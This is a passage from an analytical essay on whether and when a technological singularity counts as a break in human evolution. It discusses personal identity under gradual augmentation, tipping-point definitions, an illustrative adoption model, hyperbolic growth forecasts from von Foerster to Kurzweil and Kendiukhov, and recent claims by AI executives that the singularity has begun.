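The woman could instead upgrade gradually, in steps too small for any one of them to threaten her marriage. Suppose that each upgrade preserves 99% of her remaining original memories, tastes and habits. Nobody would call a single upgrade death, or even a change of personality. But after 100 upgrades only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original features are left, and after 500 fewer than 1%. Overlapping links still connect her to her original self, as they connected Reid's general to the boy, so on the psychological view she may well have survived. However, almost no direct connections remain, and if those are what give people a reason to care about their future selves, most of that reason has gone too.

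Parfit designed a harder thought experiment, the Combined Spectrum, which lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise. In the first case, scientists replace 1% of his body and mind with features of the actress Greta Garbo, in the next 2%, and so on up to 100%. These are alternative operations, not stages in one life. The patient is clearly Parfit in the first case and clearly not in the last. Because no single 1% increase could determine whether the patient was still him, Parfit thought that in some of the middle cases the question "Is it still me?" has no definite answer.

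Many people find this impossible to believe about themselves. Pomona College's *Problems of Philosophy* (2023) raises the objection that if a patient will wake up in a white room, either I will see that room or I won't. A follower of Parfit can reply that someone will definitely see the room, and that the only unsettled question is whether to call that person "me". The reply is consistent, but it is unlikely to comfort someone about to have surgery.

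Being human also has no sharp boundary. Every animal in a line of descent belongs to the same species as its parents, yet the human line runs back to fish. There was no first human, and if people change gradually, there may be no identifiable last one. Similarly, no single upgrade has to mark the point at which an enhanced person stops being human. Schneider's outline of the path that transhumanists hope to follow starts with an internet link in the retina in 2025, reaches posthuman status by 2060 and arrives at superintelligence by 2600.

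This is awkward for Martin's "break in human evolution", at least if the break is supposed to come through augmentation. The change could still be important, just as children and adults are very different even though there is no exact moment when a child becomes an adult. A defender of a human-centred definition can still point to the size of the total change, its speed compared with earlier evolution, or the gap between people who have changed and people who have not. An outsider or a historian might make these comparisons, but the person who takes the small steps may never notice a break. Replacement by newly built minds is different because each such mind is a new individual from the day it first runs, not an altered human.

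## What makes the change a tipping point

A society can pass a point after which a change continues by itself and is hard to undo, even if nobody notices a break in their own life. Researchers who study complex systems call this a tipping point. Writers on the singularity often borrow the term, but a change can be enormous or very fast without passing such a point.

### Threshold, feedback and difficulty of return

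van Nes, Arani and colleagues (2016), in *What Do You Mean, ‘Tipping Point’?*, traced the term to studies of racial segregation, where it described neighbourhoods that white families left in large numbers once the share of black residents passed a certain level. They recommend keeping the original loose meaning, in which runaway change beyond some threshold carries a system to a new state.

*Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a tipping point requires a self-reinforcing change, a threshold, and persistence. Persistence means that the system does not go back by itself when the original push ends.

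Self-reinforcement comes in degrees. Abrams and colleagues measure it by the loop gain, g, which is how much further change each unit of change produces:

Δx(t + 1) = g × Δx(t).

If each change causes another that is g times as large, and g is 0.5, a change of 1 leads to further changes of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. The total grows without limit only if g is at least 1. In the Arctic, one degree of warming melts enough ice to add another 0.3 to 0.5 degrees, because the exposed water is darker and absorbs more sunlight. That feedback alone would turn one degree into a total of 1.4 to 2 degrees, and the warming would then stop. Yudkowsky set the same condition for an intelligence explosion, requiring each improvement to trigger more than one other.

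A lake polluted by fertiliser shows both the threshold and the persistence. The fertiliser does little harm until algae shade out the plants on the bottom, and then the whole lake turns murky. To clear it, people usually have to cut the fertiliser far below the level at which the lake turned. The gap between the two levels is called hysteresis, and many real systems have nothing closer to a point of no return.

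A change can be fast or large without being a tipping point. The lockdowns of 2020 changed billions of lives within weeks, but most of those changes ended when the lockdowns did. World life expectancy has more than doubled since 1900 without passing any obvious threshold. Abrams and colleagues do not count even the spread of smartphones as a tipping point, because it had network effects and lock-in but no sharp threshold. An ice sheet can pass a tipping point and then take thousands of years to collapse, so the change that follows does not have to be fast.

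Some definitions don't require all three properties. Global Tipping Points' *Key concepts* (2023) allows reversible tipping points. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, also drop irreversibility and look for a lasting departure from what a model without tipping would predict. One of their reviewers objected that they had replaced such a model after it gave an obviously wrong answer, so they seemed to need the right answer beforehand. Identifying a singularity poses a similar problem, because ordinary progress already accelerates and people disagree about how it would have continued without one. The stricter definition is better here because difficulty of return is central to the idea of a singularity.

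### What Vinge, Kurzweil and Smart assert

Vinge gives the clearest threshold, the creation of the first superhuman mind. He also described a feedback loop, the intellectual runaway. In 1993 he called it "beyond any hope of control", which suggests that nobody could reverse it. But his definition includes only the threshold. In the 1998 debate, Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about speed were separate.

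That September, Vinge still thought a very hard take-off was the most likely outcome, but he had warmed to a scenario called Metaman, in which people and machines form a collective and the take-off is "gentle". He recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this version had already happened, centuries earlier. An event that a well-informed listener can place centuries in the past doesn't have a clear threshold.

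Kurzweil's account is strongest on feedback. In his "law of accelerating returns", which Sandberg sets out, each stage of evolution or technology supplies better methods for building the next. Success also attracts more resources, so the growth rate itself increases. Kurzweil adds that the transformation of human life will be irreversible, but he does not identify a threshold. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* describes his singularity as "basically, an irreversible turning point", but his curve has no turning point, because a quantity that doubles every year does so both before and after 2045, and no point on the curve differs in kind from the others. He could have placed the threshold at the merger, when the link between brain and computer becomes good enough for machine thinking to join human thinking, but he bases his forecast on the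 curve.

The futurist John Smart, of the Acceleration Studies Foundation, proposes that the universe both evolves and develops, somewhat as an organism does, and that increasingly "postbiological" intelligence is emerging on Earth at an accelerating rate (Smart, 2009). He calls this speculative philosophy. An organism's development is hard to reverse, but it follows a programme, and no small push decides whether an embryo will grow a heart. If intelligence leaves biology in the same way, the change could be irreversible without passing a tipping point, and human actions would make little difference.

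### People as parts of something larger

When water freezes, its molecules stay the same but their arrangement changes. On the phase-transition view of the singularity, people might likewise become parts of something new, even if no individual became cleverer.

Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist who died in 1955, was the forerunner of this view. He thought evolution tends towards greater complexity and consciousness. He expected human minds to draw together into a "noosphere", a layer of thought around the Earth, and finally to converge on an "Omega Point" in God, where each person would become more fully themselves. His vision was religious, and he gave no mechanism that a biologist could test.

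The cyberneticist Valentin Turchin described the same kind of step without the theology. In his "metasystem transition", separate systems come under a new level of control, which at first does little more than coordinate them. Later the parts specialise, and the control becomes more effective. Sandberg points out that the idea is mostly qualitative, and that the transition is undefined until someone models how the parts behave.

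Francis Heylighen, another cyberneticist, described more of a mechanism. He argues that when resources are scarce, those who do more with less have an advantage, so goods and information move with less and less friction. People also leave their solutions in a shared medium, such as a library or a website, where others find and improve them. A better medium speeds up further improvements, including improvements to the medium itself. Heylighen predicts that this will produce a global superorganism fairly soon. The feedback is believable, but it doesn't establish when a well-connected population becomes an organism.

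In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the biologist Paul Rainey counts a group as a new individual when groups themselves vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, so that natural selection acts on groups as well as on their members. Multicellular life began this way. The cells in an animal still divide, but they have lost their independence. Nearly all of them die with the body, and those that go back to multiplying for their own benefit form cancers.

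Rainey reports an experiment in which selection on groups outweighed selection on their members. His colleagues mixed red and green fluorescent bacteria, which look yellow in equal proportions, in 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and started two new ones from samples of each survivor. The faster-growing green bacteria took over within 35 rounds when the survivors were chosen at random, but both colours persisted when the researchers kept the yellowest communities.

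Rainey doubts that people could form a superorganism like a beehive, because human societies do not produce offspring societies that resemble them. He thinks a union of people and AI is much more likely. If the law required everyone to carry an AI device and copy its contents to their children's devices, pairs of person and device would vary and pass on their traits together. Selection could then make each partner more dependent on the other.

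Rainey calls such a transition "imminently realizable", but it would probably take a long time. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, whereas 35 human generations take roughly 900 to 1,000 years. A government could impose the rule quickly, but selection would take far longer to make the rule unnecessary. Rainey could reply that dependence on AI might grow much faster than genes change, because AI, unlike a hammer, learns and responds to its user at once. But that dependence would be learned, so a child who grew up without the device would not have it.

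In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) also observes that tools and language reshaped human evolution without creating a new kind of individual. A central AI that guided everyone's affairs but never reproduced would do the same. But some researchers think a human superorganism already exists. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a proposal that it emerged more than half a million years ago, when bands of people joined into tribes with distinct cultures.

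A new individual need not be a superhuman mind. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, asks what else a human–AI composite would need to count as a single thinker. A beehive passes Rainey's test but isn't superintelligent, so humanity could go through a phase transition without reaching Vinge's singularity.

### A model of adoption

Augmentation could also tip because people feel they have to keep up with one another. The model below is an illustration with invented numbers. Let p be the share of people who are augmented, and suppose that it changes according to

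dp/dt = p(1 − p)(bp − c).

Here c combines the price, risk and discomfort of augmentation. The term bp is the pressure from augmented rivals, for example in competition for jobs, and it grows with their number. The factor p(1 − p) makes change slow when almost nobody or almost everybody is augmented.

The share of people who are augmented, p, grows if bp is greater than c and shrinks if bp is less than c, so the threshold is p = c/b. With b = 10 and c = 2, the threshold is 0.2. If 19% of people are augmented, the share falls towards zero, and if 21% are, it rises towards 100%.

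The change is gradual at the threshold and speeds up later. The rise from 21% to 50% takes 1.75 units of the model's time, while the rise from 50% to 95% takes only 0.54. People would probably not notice the change until well after it had become hard to stop.

Reversing augmentation is much harder than avoiding it would have been. Once nearly everyone is augmented, the pressure is close to 10, so people give up augmentation only if the cost exceeds 10, five times the original figure. At any cost between 0 and 10, the model has two stable outcomes, nobody augmented or everybody augmented, and which one occurs depends on history.

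A few enthusiasts could never start the process at the original cost, but a temporary drop in cost might start it. If c fell to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 5%, and a group of 6%, perhaps patients and soldiers, would begin to grow. Once the group passed 20%, raising c back to 2 would no longer stop its growth.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each case in the table starts just above its threshold, if it has one. The last column gives the total cost, including any penalty, that would reverse the change.

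| Case | Threshold | Final share | Cost needed to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20% | 100% | Above 10 |
| 30% of people always refuse | 20% | 70% | Above 7 |
| An early legal penalty adds 3 to the cost | 50% | 100% | Above 10 |
| A law cuts the pressure from rivals, b, to 1.5 | Out of reach | 0% | – |
| Augmentation is also worth 1 without rivals | 10% | 100% | Above 11 |
| Augmentation is worth 3 and rivals don't matter | None | 100% | Above 3 |

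Personal preference limits how far augmentation can spread. If 30% of people refuse on principle, the rest can still reach the tipping point, but the pressure to adopt never rises above 7. If more than 80% refuse, adoption cannot reach the threshold.

A legal penalty of 3 more than doubles the threshold if it takes effect early, but if it comes after everyone is augmented, the total cost is only 5 and nobody stops. A law against favouring augmented people at work or in exams could be more effective, because it reduces the pressure directly. If b fell to 1.5, below the cost of 2, even a fully augmented society would go back. The fivefold figure therefore applies only when a society tries to reverse augmentation by raising its cost. A single country might struggle to use either method, since its citizens would still face rivals abroad.

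A benefit that doesn't depend on what rivals do lowers the threshold and can remove it. A drug that prevented dementia, for example, would be worth taking even if nobody else took it. In the last row of the table, augmentation spreads from the first user to everyone along an ordinary S-shaped curve, with no tipping point, and people abandon it as soon as it is no longer worth having.

The model cannot show that augmentation will reach a tipping point, because the threshold is built into its assumption that the pressure to augment starts at zero and grows with the number of rivals. It also assumes that people can give up an augmentation, but someone born with edited genes cannot. Current brain implants fit the model poorly because they restore lost abilities and put little pressure on healthy people. AI assistants need no surgery and are useful even to people with no rivals, so their spread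 probably resembles the last row more than the first.

### Who has to cross?

The 20% threshold is about 1.7 billion of the world's 8.3 billion people. Vinge's singularity requires only one superhuman mind. Sandberg distinguishes a local singularity, in which one entity or a small group takes off, from a global one that involves the whole economy.

In the original model, each augmented person puts the same pressure on everyone else, but a superhuman mind might exert far more. If each one exerted as much as a thousand people do in the model, the threshold would fall to 0.02%, or about 1.7 million people. A small elite could then tip everyone else, provided it competed with them for the same things.

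Gregory Benford, a physicist and science-fiction writer, expected the elite to go its own way. In his comment for the 1998 debate, quoted in Nielsen's reply, he wrote that "most of humanity won't take part". He thought glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the separation, much as a resistive term stops an equation from running off to infinity. The few who did get beyond view would hardly affect the rest. But they would still need food, shelter and protection from "the slings and arrows of outraged humanity", and any physical power they had would depend on dealing with ordinary people.

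Nielsen thought the main claim needed more evidence. A superintelligence might get around the obstacles, and an interruption might only delay everyone else. Benford's comment is also somewhat inconsistent, since people who barely noticed the singularity would have little reason to be outraged by it. But Nielsen took from it the useful point that an individual may make the transition very quickly while a large group takes much longer, and a forecast for one is little help in predicting the other.

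If Benford was right, Vinge's singularity would leave most human lives much as they were, and it would be odd to call that a break in human evolution. Requiring the whole species to cross seems too strict, because a single village that refused could postpone the singularity forever. Requiring a majority is more sensible, although any exact percentage would be arbitrary.

A further difficulty with treating the singularity as both human-centred and a tipping point is that the tipping point comes before the change in humanity that the definition is about. In the original model, society tips when 20% of people are augmented and the other 80% are unchanged. The singularity has then happened if it is defined by the tipping point, but not if it is defined by what most people have become, even though it may by then be very hard to prevent. The tipping point does mark when people are about to lose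 the choice, which is arguably more useful to know than when most of them have changed.

### Has this kind of break happened before?

Chaisson (2012), in *A Singular Universe of Many Singularities*, concludes that a technological singularity is near, but that it is "neither more nor less significant than many other earlier singularities", such as the origins of life, multicellular organisms and language. Chaisson measures complexity by the energy that flows through each unit of a system's mass. In watts per kilogram, the Sun comes to about 0.0002, a human body to 2, a human brain to 15, a laptop to 28 and a Boeing 747 to 2,700. The figure has risen faster and faster over the history of the universe.

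Eden read this as a rejection of discontinuity. Chaisson's examples suggest a milder claim, because they include multicellular life, which was clearly a discontinuity. He denies that the next one will be unique or more important than the others, and people can agree with that and still expect society to reach a tipping point.

In a reply printed with the chapter, the physicist Theodore Modis objected that nobody would accept that riding a bicycle is ten times as complex as playing the violin, though Chaisson's figures put it at four times. He also objected, fairly, that the figures make a jet engine a thousand times as complex as a mammal. Chaisson admits that his data cannot show whether machines will displace people, merge with them or coexist with them. Those questions matter to a human-centred definition, because an event can be minor on a cosmic scale and still be disastrous for those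 it affects, as the extinction of the dinosaurs was.

A more troubling objection is that people have long used technology to change their own minds. In *A World of Views*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) describe a continuous process in which intelligence has been escaping the limits of biology since the first toolmakers, about 2.5 million years ago. They suggest that readers at the library of Alexandria, or witnesses of the scientific revolution, may have felt much as people do now. Writing in particular gave people a memory outside their heads and let them follow arguments too long to hold in mind. It was also self-reinforcing, because the more people wrote down, the more useful reading became.

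Speed might make the change a tipping point. Abrams and colleagues describe systems that tip because conditions change faster than the systems can adapt, although the systems would have survived the same change if it had come slowly. Societies had thousands of years to adapt to writing. If augmentation spread within twenty years, schools, courts and families might fail to keep up. That would be a reason to expect more disruption, but it wouldn't show that people had changed more deeply.

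Permanence is not a clear difference either. The Greeks lost writing for about four centuries after their Bronze Age palaces collapsed, so even a successful technology of the mind can disappear. Implants might disappear more easily, since they need factories and surgeons, and the children of people who have them would be born with ordinary brains. Edited genes would be harder to lose because they can be inherited.

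A child from a society without writing can learn to read in a few years and join the literate world. If augmented people had what Vinge called strong superhumanity, no amount of teaching would let an ordinary person catch up. This is the best reason to distinguish augmentation from writing and other tools that people can learn to use. Researchers could test the claim by giving able volunteers years of the best available teaching and measuring how much of the gap remained. Nobody can run the test yet, because no augmented person has an intellectual ability that an ordinary student couldn't learn.

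## When the break is dated, and whether it has begun

Forecasters have predicted dates for the singularity, or something like it, since the 1960s. They usually extend the curve of a growing quantity, such as population or computing power, and look for a year in which something extraordinary happens. Whether there is such a year depends on the shape of the curve.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

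A quantity x grows exponentially if its rate of growth, x′, is proportional to its size:

x′ = kx, so x = x₀eᵏᵗ.

A quantity that grows exponentially at a constant rate k doubles every (ln 2)/k. From any year on the curve, the past looks flat and the future looks steep. No point on the curve is special, so a forecaster who wants a date from it must first choose a threshold.

Growth is hyperbolic if the rate is proportional to the square of the size:

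x′ = kx², so x = 1/(k(T − t)), where T = 1/(kx₀).

On this curve, x becomes infinite at a specific date, T. Each doubling takes half the time remaining before T. Suppose x starts at 1 and grows at first by 1% a year, so that T is 100 years. It reaches 2 after 50 years, 4 after 75, 8 after 87.5 and about 1,000 after 99.9. An exponential curve that starts at the same 1% a year reaches only 2.7 after a century.

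Sandberg explains that the square isn't essential, because if x′ = gxᵖ, any power p above 1 takes x to infinity in a finite time. Many economists choose equations that rule this out, on the reasonable ground that nobody can have infinite knowledge. Sandberg replies that an equation can describe growth accurately for a long time and stop applying before x becomes infinite.

He also sets out a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which human numbers grow hyperbolically. Let L be the population, A the level of technology and Y total output:

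Y = Y₀(AL)¹⁻ᵅ and A′ = BLA.

Here α, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly extra workers become less productive, and B measures how inventive people are. The equation for A′ means that more people have more ideas, and that each idea builds on existing technology. Kremer also assumes that output per person stays at subsistence level, because people turn any surplus into more children. Population then rises with technology, technology rises faster with a larger population, and the two equations combine into

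L′ = [B(1 − α)/α]L².

### The forecast for 13 November 2026

The best-known date from a hyperbolic curve has just passed. In November 1960, the journal *Science* published *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, by the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and arrived at

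N = 179 billion / τ⁰·⁹⁹,

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years left until late 2026. Because the power is so close to 1, this is almost exactly the hyperbola above. On the final day the population would be infinite, and people would be "squeezed to death".

Their reasoning resembled Kremer's. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, explains that von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Von Foerster thought famine, disease and war would not necessarily hold humans back, because people can organise and develop technology to overcome them. He expected larger populations to do this better.

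The formula worked well for decades. The table compares its values with the actual population. The dates for 3 to 6 billion people come from Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), the date for 8 billion from the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026), and the January 2026 figure from Statistics Times' *world population*. The formula's values are for mid-year, except in the last row.

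| Date | Formula | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3 billion |
| 1974 | 3.6 billion | 4 billion |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5 billion |
| 1999 | 6.8 billion | 6 billion |
| 2023 | 54 billion | 8 billion |
| 1 January 2026 | 205 billion | 8.27 billion |

By the start of 2026, the formula's population figure was too high by a factor of 25. But in 1987, Umpleby published a paper called *World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule*. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, about halfway to doomsday. Gibbs (2026) reports in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* that MacEachern dates the start of the formula's failure to around 1993.

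The process behind the curve had changed much earlier. For the formula to hold, the population had to grow by 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 53% at the start of 2025. The actual growth rate peaked at 2.28% in 1963, according to Statistics Times, or at 2.1% in 1970, according to Johansen and Sornette, and had fallen to 0.84% by 2025. The totals still looked right long after growth began to slow because the population was already slightly above the curve in 1960, was further above it by 1974 and stayed above it into the 1990s. A long run of successful predictions, when used as evidence for a singularity date, can therefore continue after the underlying process has changed.

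The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster hadn't allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. In Kremer's terms, extra output began to make people richer instead of more numerous, which broke the feedback loop. Cohen's criticism is right about the formula but slightly unfair to von Foerster, who wanted people to lower the birth rate deliberately. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, recalls discussing the paper with him and describes the forecast as tongue-in-cheek. Rocha says its larger point was that past data cannot predict a system that adapts.

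The exact day was certainly a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and the calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Even if doomsday moves to the latest date in that range and the rest of the formula stays the same, it gives about 29 billion people for the start of 2026, far more than the actual population.

MacEachern found a better prediction in a letter among von Foerster's papers. A housewife from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, wrote it in November 1960 after reading about the article in *Time*. She argued that if women could have only the children they wanted, overpopulation would soon stop being a problem.

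### Dates as changes of regime

Johansen and Sornette argue that real quantities never become infinite, but that a curve heading towards infinity signals "an important transition or change of regime", which is a more useful way to read such dates. Their example is a coin spinning on a table. In the idealised equations, it makes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin rattles faster and faster until friction stops it, but the equations are still right that the motion is about to end.

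Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted curves to world population, world output and several stock-market indices, and dated the transition to 2052, give or take ten years. Population growth had peaked about 80 years before that date, and they took the slowdown as a sign that the transition had already begun, since 80 years is only 4% of the 2,000 years they studied.

Von Foerster's curve could therefore be wrong in predicting an infinite population and still reflect a real change, since a long acceleration in growth did end in the late twentieth century. But the theory is hard to refute, because faster growth would count as evidence that the transition was approaching, and slower growth counts as evidence that it has started.

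The date is also less certain than "give or take ten years" suggests. Curves with the date fixed in advance at 2030, 2040 or 2050 all captured the recent acceleration. When Johansen and Sornette fitted a simple curve without fixing the date, they got 2078. A more elaborate curve, with oscillations that speed up as the date approaches, gave 2056 in its best fit and 2079 in another. The ten-year margin comes from fitting the elaborate curve to eight versions of the population data and excluding one whose result was inconsistent with the rest.

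One of Johansen and Sornette's curves, extended forward, put the Dow Jones share index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. They warned readers to take the later part of the curve with a "hand-full of salt". The index rose more slowly than the curve. It first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and had only just passed 50,000 in February 2026.

They also leave open what the new regime would be. A smaller population, a slower economy or a race of posthumans would each qualify, so their date can't support a human-centred definition without a separate argument about what would happen to people.

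### What happens to the curve if AI becomes the engineer

For AI, the argument for hyperbolic growth is that the thing that improves also does the improving. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, turns this into a simple calculation. Let A be the level of AI and I the fixed intelligence of human engineers. As long as people do the engineering, A grows exponentially:

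A′ = kIA.

Once A reaches I, AI does the engineering better than people can, so A takes the place of I and growth becomes hyperbolic:

A′ = kA².

Kendiukhov uses processor performance to represent A and assumes that it doubles every 18 months, or grows 58.7% a year. If human engineers start out 100 times as capable as AI, AI needs ln 100 / ln 1.587 years, or about ten years, to catch up. A then becomes infinite after another 1 / ln 1.587 years, or about two years and two months. The total is about 12 years, which would put the date around 2032, though Kendiukhov offers the numbers only as an illustration.

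The result hardly depends on where AI starts. If the gap between people and AI is ten times as large as Kendiukhov assumed, catching up takes only five years longer. But it depends heavily on how much more intelligence speeds up research. Replace the square with another power, p, and keep the growth rate the same at the moment of catching up. The wait from that moment to infinity is then

1 / ((p − 1) × ln 1.587) years.

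This comes to 2.2 years if p is 2, 4.3 years if p is 1.5 and about 22 years if p is 1.1. If p is 1, growth stays exponential and never reaches infinity. As Kendiukhov also points out, growth never reaches infinity if its rate depends only on the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence, although it is still faster than exponential. Good ideas may well get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so a value of p close to 1 or below it is quite possible.

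Kendiukhov defines a weak singularity as machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence, and a strong one as machine intelligence approaching infinity in a finite time. He prefers the strong definition because, he argues, a strong singularity implies every other kind. That is wrong for human-centred definitions. Human intelligence, I, is constant in the equations, so machine intelligence could approach infinity without people changing at all.

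His model suggests that if AI is starting to speed up its own development, its progress should bend upwards on a logarithmic chart, where exponential growth is a straight line. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this time horizon had risen from about an hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in 2025, was about seven months, so the line has bent upwards.

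If the growth were hyperbolic and the next doubling took 3.6 months, the time horizon would become infinite after 7.2 months, around the middle of 2027. Two doubling times are far too little evidence to conclude this, since an exponential curve that had become steeper would look the same so far. Even so, an infinite time horizon is less absurd than an infinite population, because it would mean only that the length of a task no longer limited what AI could do.

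### Where Kurzweil's 2045 comes from

Kurzweil's curve is not hyperbolic, so he had to choose a threshold. In *The Singularity Is Near* he estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Ten billion brains, a little more than the world has, would perform 10²⁶. He then made two assumptions about the mid-2040s: that $1,000 would buy another 10²⁶ calculations per second, and that the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. A trillion dollars is a billion lots of $1,000, so the computers built in one year would perform

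10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second.

Kurzweil set the date of the singularity at 2045 because he expected machine intelligence to have a billion times the capacity of all human brains together by then, a change he considered profound enough to mark the break.

Kurzweil's date depends on his choice of a billion as the threshold, which the calculation does not require. He expected each year's new computers to equal all human brains as early as the early 2030s, but said that this would not yet be the singularity because it would not expand human intelligence enough. The date would be earlier with a factor of a thousand and later with a factor of a trillion.

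The estimate for the brain is equally uncertain. Kendiukhov cites a range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, with a median of 10¹⁹. If the median is right, Kurzweil's threshold should be a thousand times higher, and reaching it would take about ten more doublings.

The number of years that adds depends on how fast computing power per dollar grows. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, or perhaps 10²⁰ with specialised chips and borrowed computers. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ by 2045 would take 30 doublings in about 13 years, or one every five months. At one doubling a year, the figure would reach 10²⁶ in about 2062. The table shows how the date moves from 2045 at each speed.

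| Brain's calculations per second | Change in doublings | Date at one doubling a year | Date at one every five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹³ | 8 fewer | 2037 | 2041 |
| 10¹⁶ (Kurzweil) | – | 2045 | 2045 |
| 10¹⁹ | 10 more | 2055 | 2049 |
| 10²⁵ | 30 more | 2075 | 2058 |

Kurzweil defines the singularity by what happens to people, but his calculation only shows when there might be enough computing power to expand human intelligence enormously. The expansion itself depends on the link to the brain, and no one has a comparable curve for progress on that link. His defenders often point out that the forecast is robust, since changing one input by a factor of a billion moves the date by only a few decades. This is a fair point about computing power only.

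In his 2024 sequel, Kurzweil kept 2045 as his date for the singularity and predicted human-level AI by 2029 and brains linked to the cloud during the 2030s. Vinge also relied on the growth of computer hardware, but he dated only the first superhuman intelligence. In 1993 he wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. It did not come before 2005, and 2030 is four years away.

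| Source | Date | What the date marks | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1978 | Intelligence explosion | A guess |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Late 2026, ± 5.5 years | Infinite population | Hyperbolic curve |
| Vinge | 2005–2030 | First superhuman intelligence | Trend in hardware |
| Kendiukhov | About 2032 | Infinite machine intelligence | Illustrative model |
| Kurzweil | About 2045 | Merger of people and machines | Trend in computing power and a chosen threshold |
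| Johansen and Sornette | 2052 ± 10 years | Change of regime | Fits to population and economic data |

Only Kurzweil's date refers to a change in humans themselves. Sam Altman gave a broader range for much the same event in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*. He wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley for when humans and machines will merge, or when machines will surpass humans, fall between 2025 and 2075.

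### Announcements that it has begun

Since 2025, the heads of AI companies have begun to talk about the singularity in the present tense. Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, opens "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He was thinking mainly of the intelligence explosion. AI was helping researchers build better AI, which he called a "larval version of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is another name for Good's feedback loop.

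The event horizon in Altman's opening sentence comes from a different definition, the prediction horizon, but he went on to predict what lay beyond it. He correctly expected systems that could produce new insights in 2026, and he expected robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027. He also thought that people in the 2030s would still love their families and swim in lakes, and that only some would choose to "plug in" to computers. By a human-centred definition, the singularity had yet to happen in the world he described.

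In January 2026, David Holz, the founder of the image-generation company Midjourney, wrote on X that he had done more coding projects over the Christmas break than in the previous ten years. Musk replied, "We have entered the Singularity," and called 2026 the year of the singularity, but he did not define the term. If Holz's coding output is the evidence, the definition must be something like accelerating change, which is very easy to meet. That definition also fits badly with Musk's October remarks about a biological bootloader, which imply that the important event is digital minds taking over from humans, and this has not happened.

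In July 2026, Altman told a podcast, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) described the singularity as the point at which AI can improve itself. In the remarks it quoted, Altman didn't define the term and said only that he and others used to talk about this moment at the lunch table "in a very not-serious way". If ABC News understood him correctly, some evidence supports his claim. AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, and METR finds that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. But people still choose the goals, pay for the computers and decide which model to train next.

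Less than five months later, on 6 December, Altman said on another podcast that "we are on the eve of the singularity", which placed its start in the future. Yet he had already said that we passed the event horizon in 2025 and were inside the singularity by July. He may have been speaking loosely, but the statements are consistent if the definition changed. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes the December remark to mean the point where change outruns people's ability to follow it. AI could well have begun to improve itself in July while people could still follow events in December.

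In the same interview, Altman treated full recursive self-improvement as something that had not yet happened. He was not very confident that it would go well for people, and wanted shared limits on how fast and how far it could go. According to *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026), he wanted to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so that people can still understand it and "make good predictions about the future". That would amount to a rule against crossing the prediction horizon.

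He added that the limit need not last forever, "because I think people will get smarter". This is the only part of the announcements that concerns a change in people, and it reverses the usual order. In Kurzweil's story, superhuman AI comes first and helps to enlarge human minds. Under Altman's limit, people would have to become more intelligent before AI could get much further ahead. He didn't explain what would make them smarter, and the evidence so far is discouraging. People have learned new ideas from superhuman programs but remain far below their level. If people improve that slowly, a limit tied to human understanding would hold AI back for a very long time, and companies would be under great pressure to abandon it.

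Altman and Musk both run companies that sell AI, and announcing that history has reached its turning point is good publicity. This doesn't mean they are insincere, but Sanders notes that the singularity has no agreed threshold, so neither risks being shown wrong.

### Claims that people have already changed

Other writers look for the change in people's lives. *We Are Already Post-Human* (Gardels, October 2026) draws on the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles, who holds that people now think and decide jointly with chips, routers and other devices. If all these devices crashed, nobody could fly an aeroplane, run the stock market or get food to the shops. Gardels therefore places humanity partway to the singularity, which he defines as the full fusion of humans and intelligent machines.

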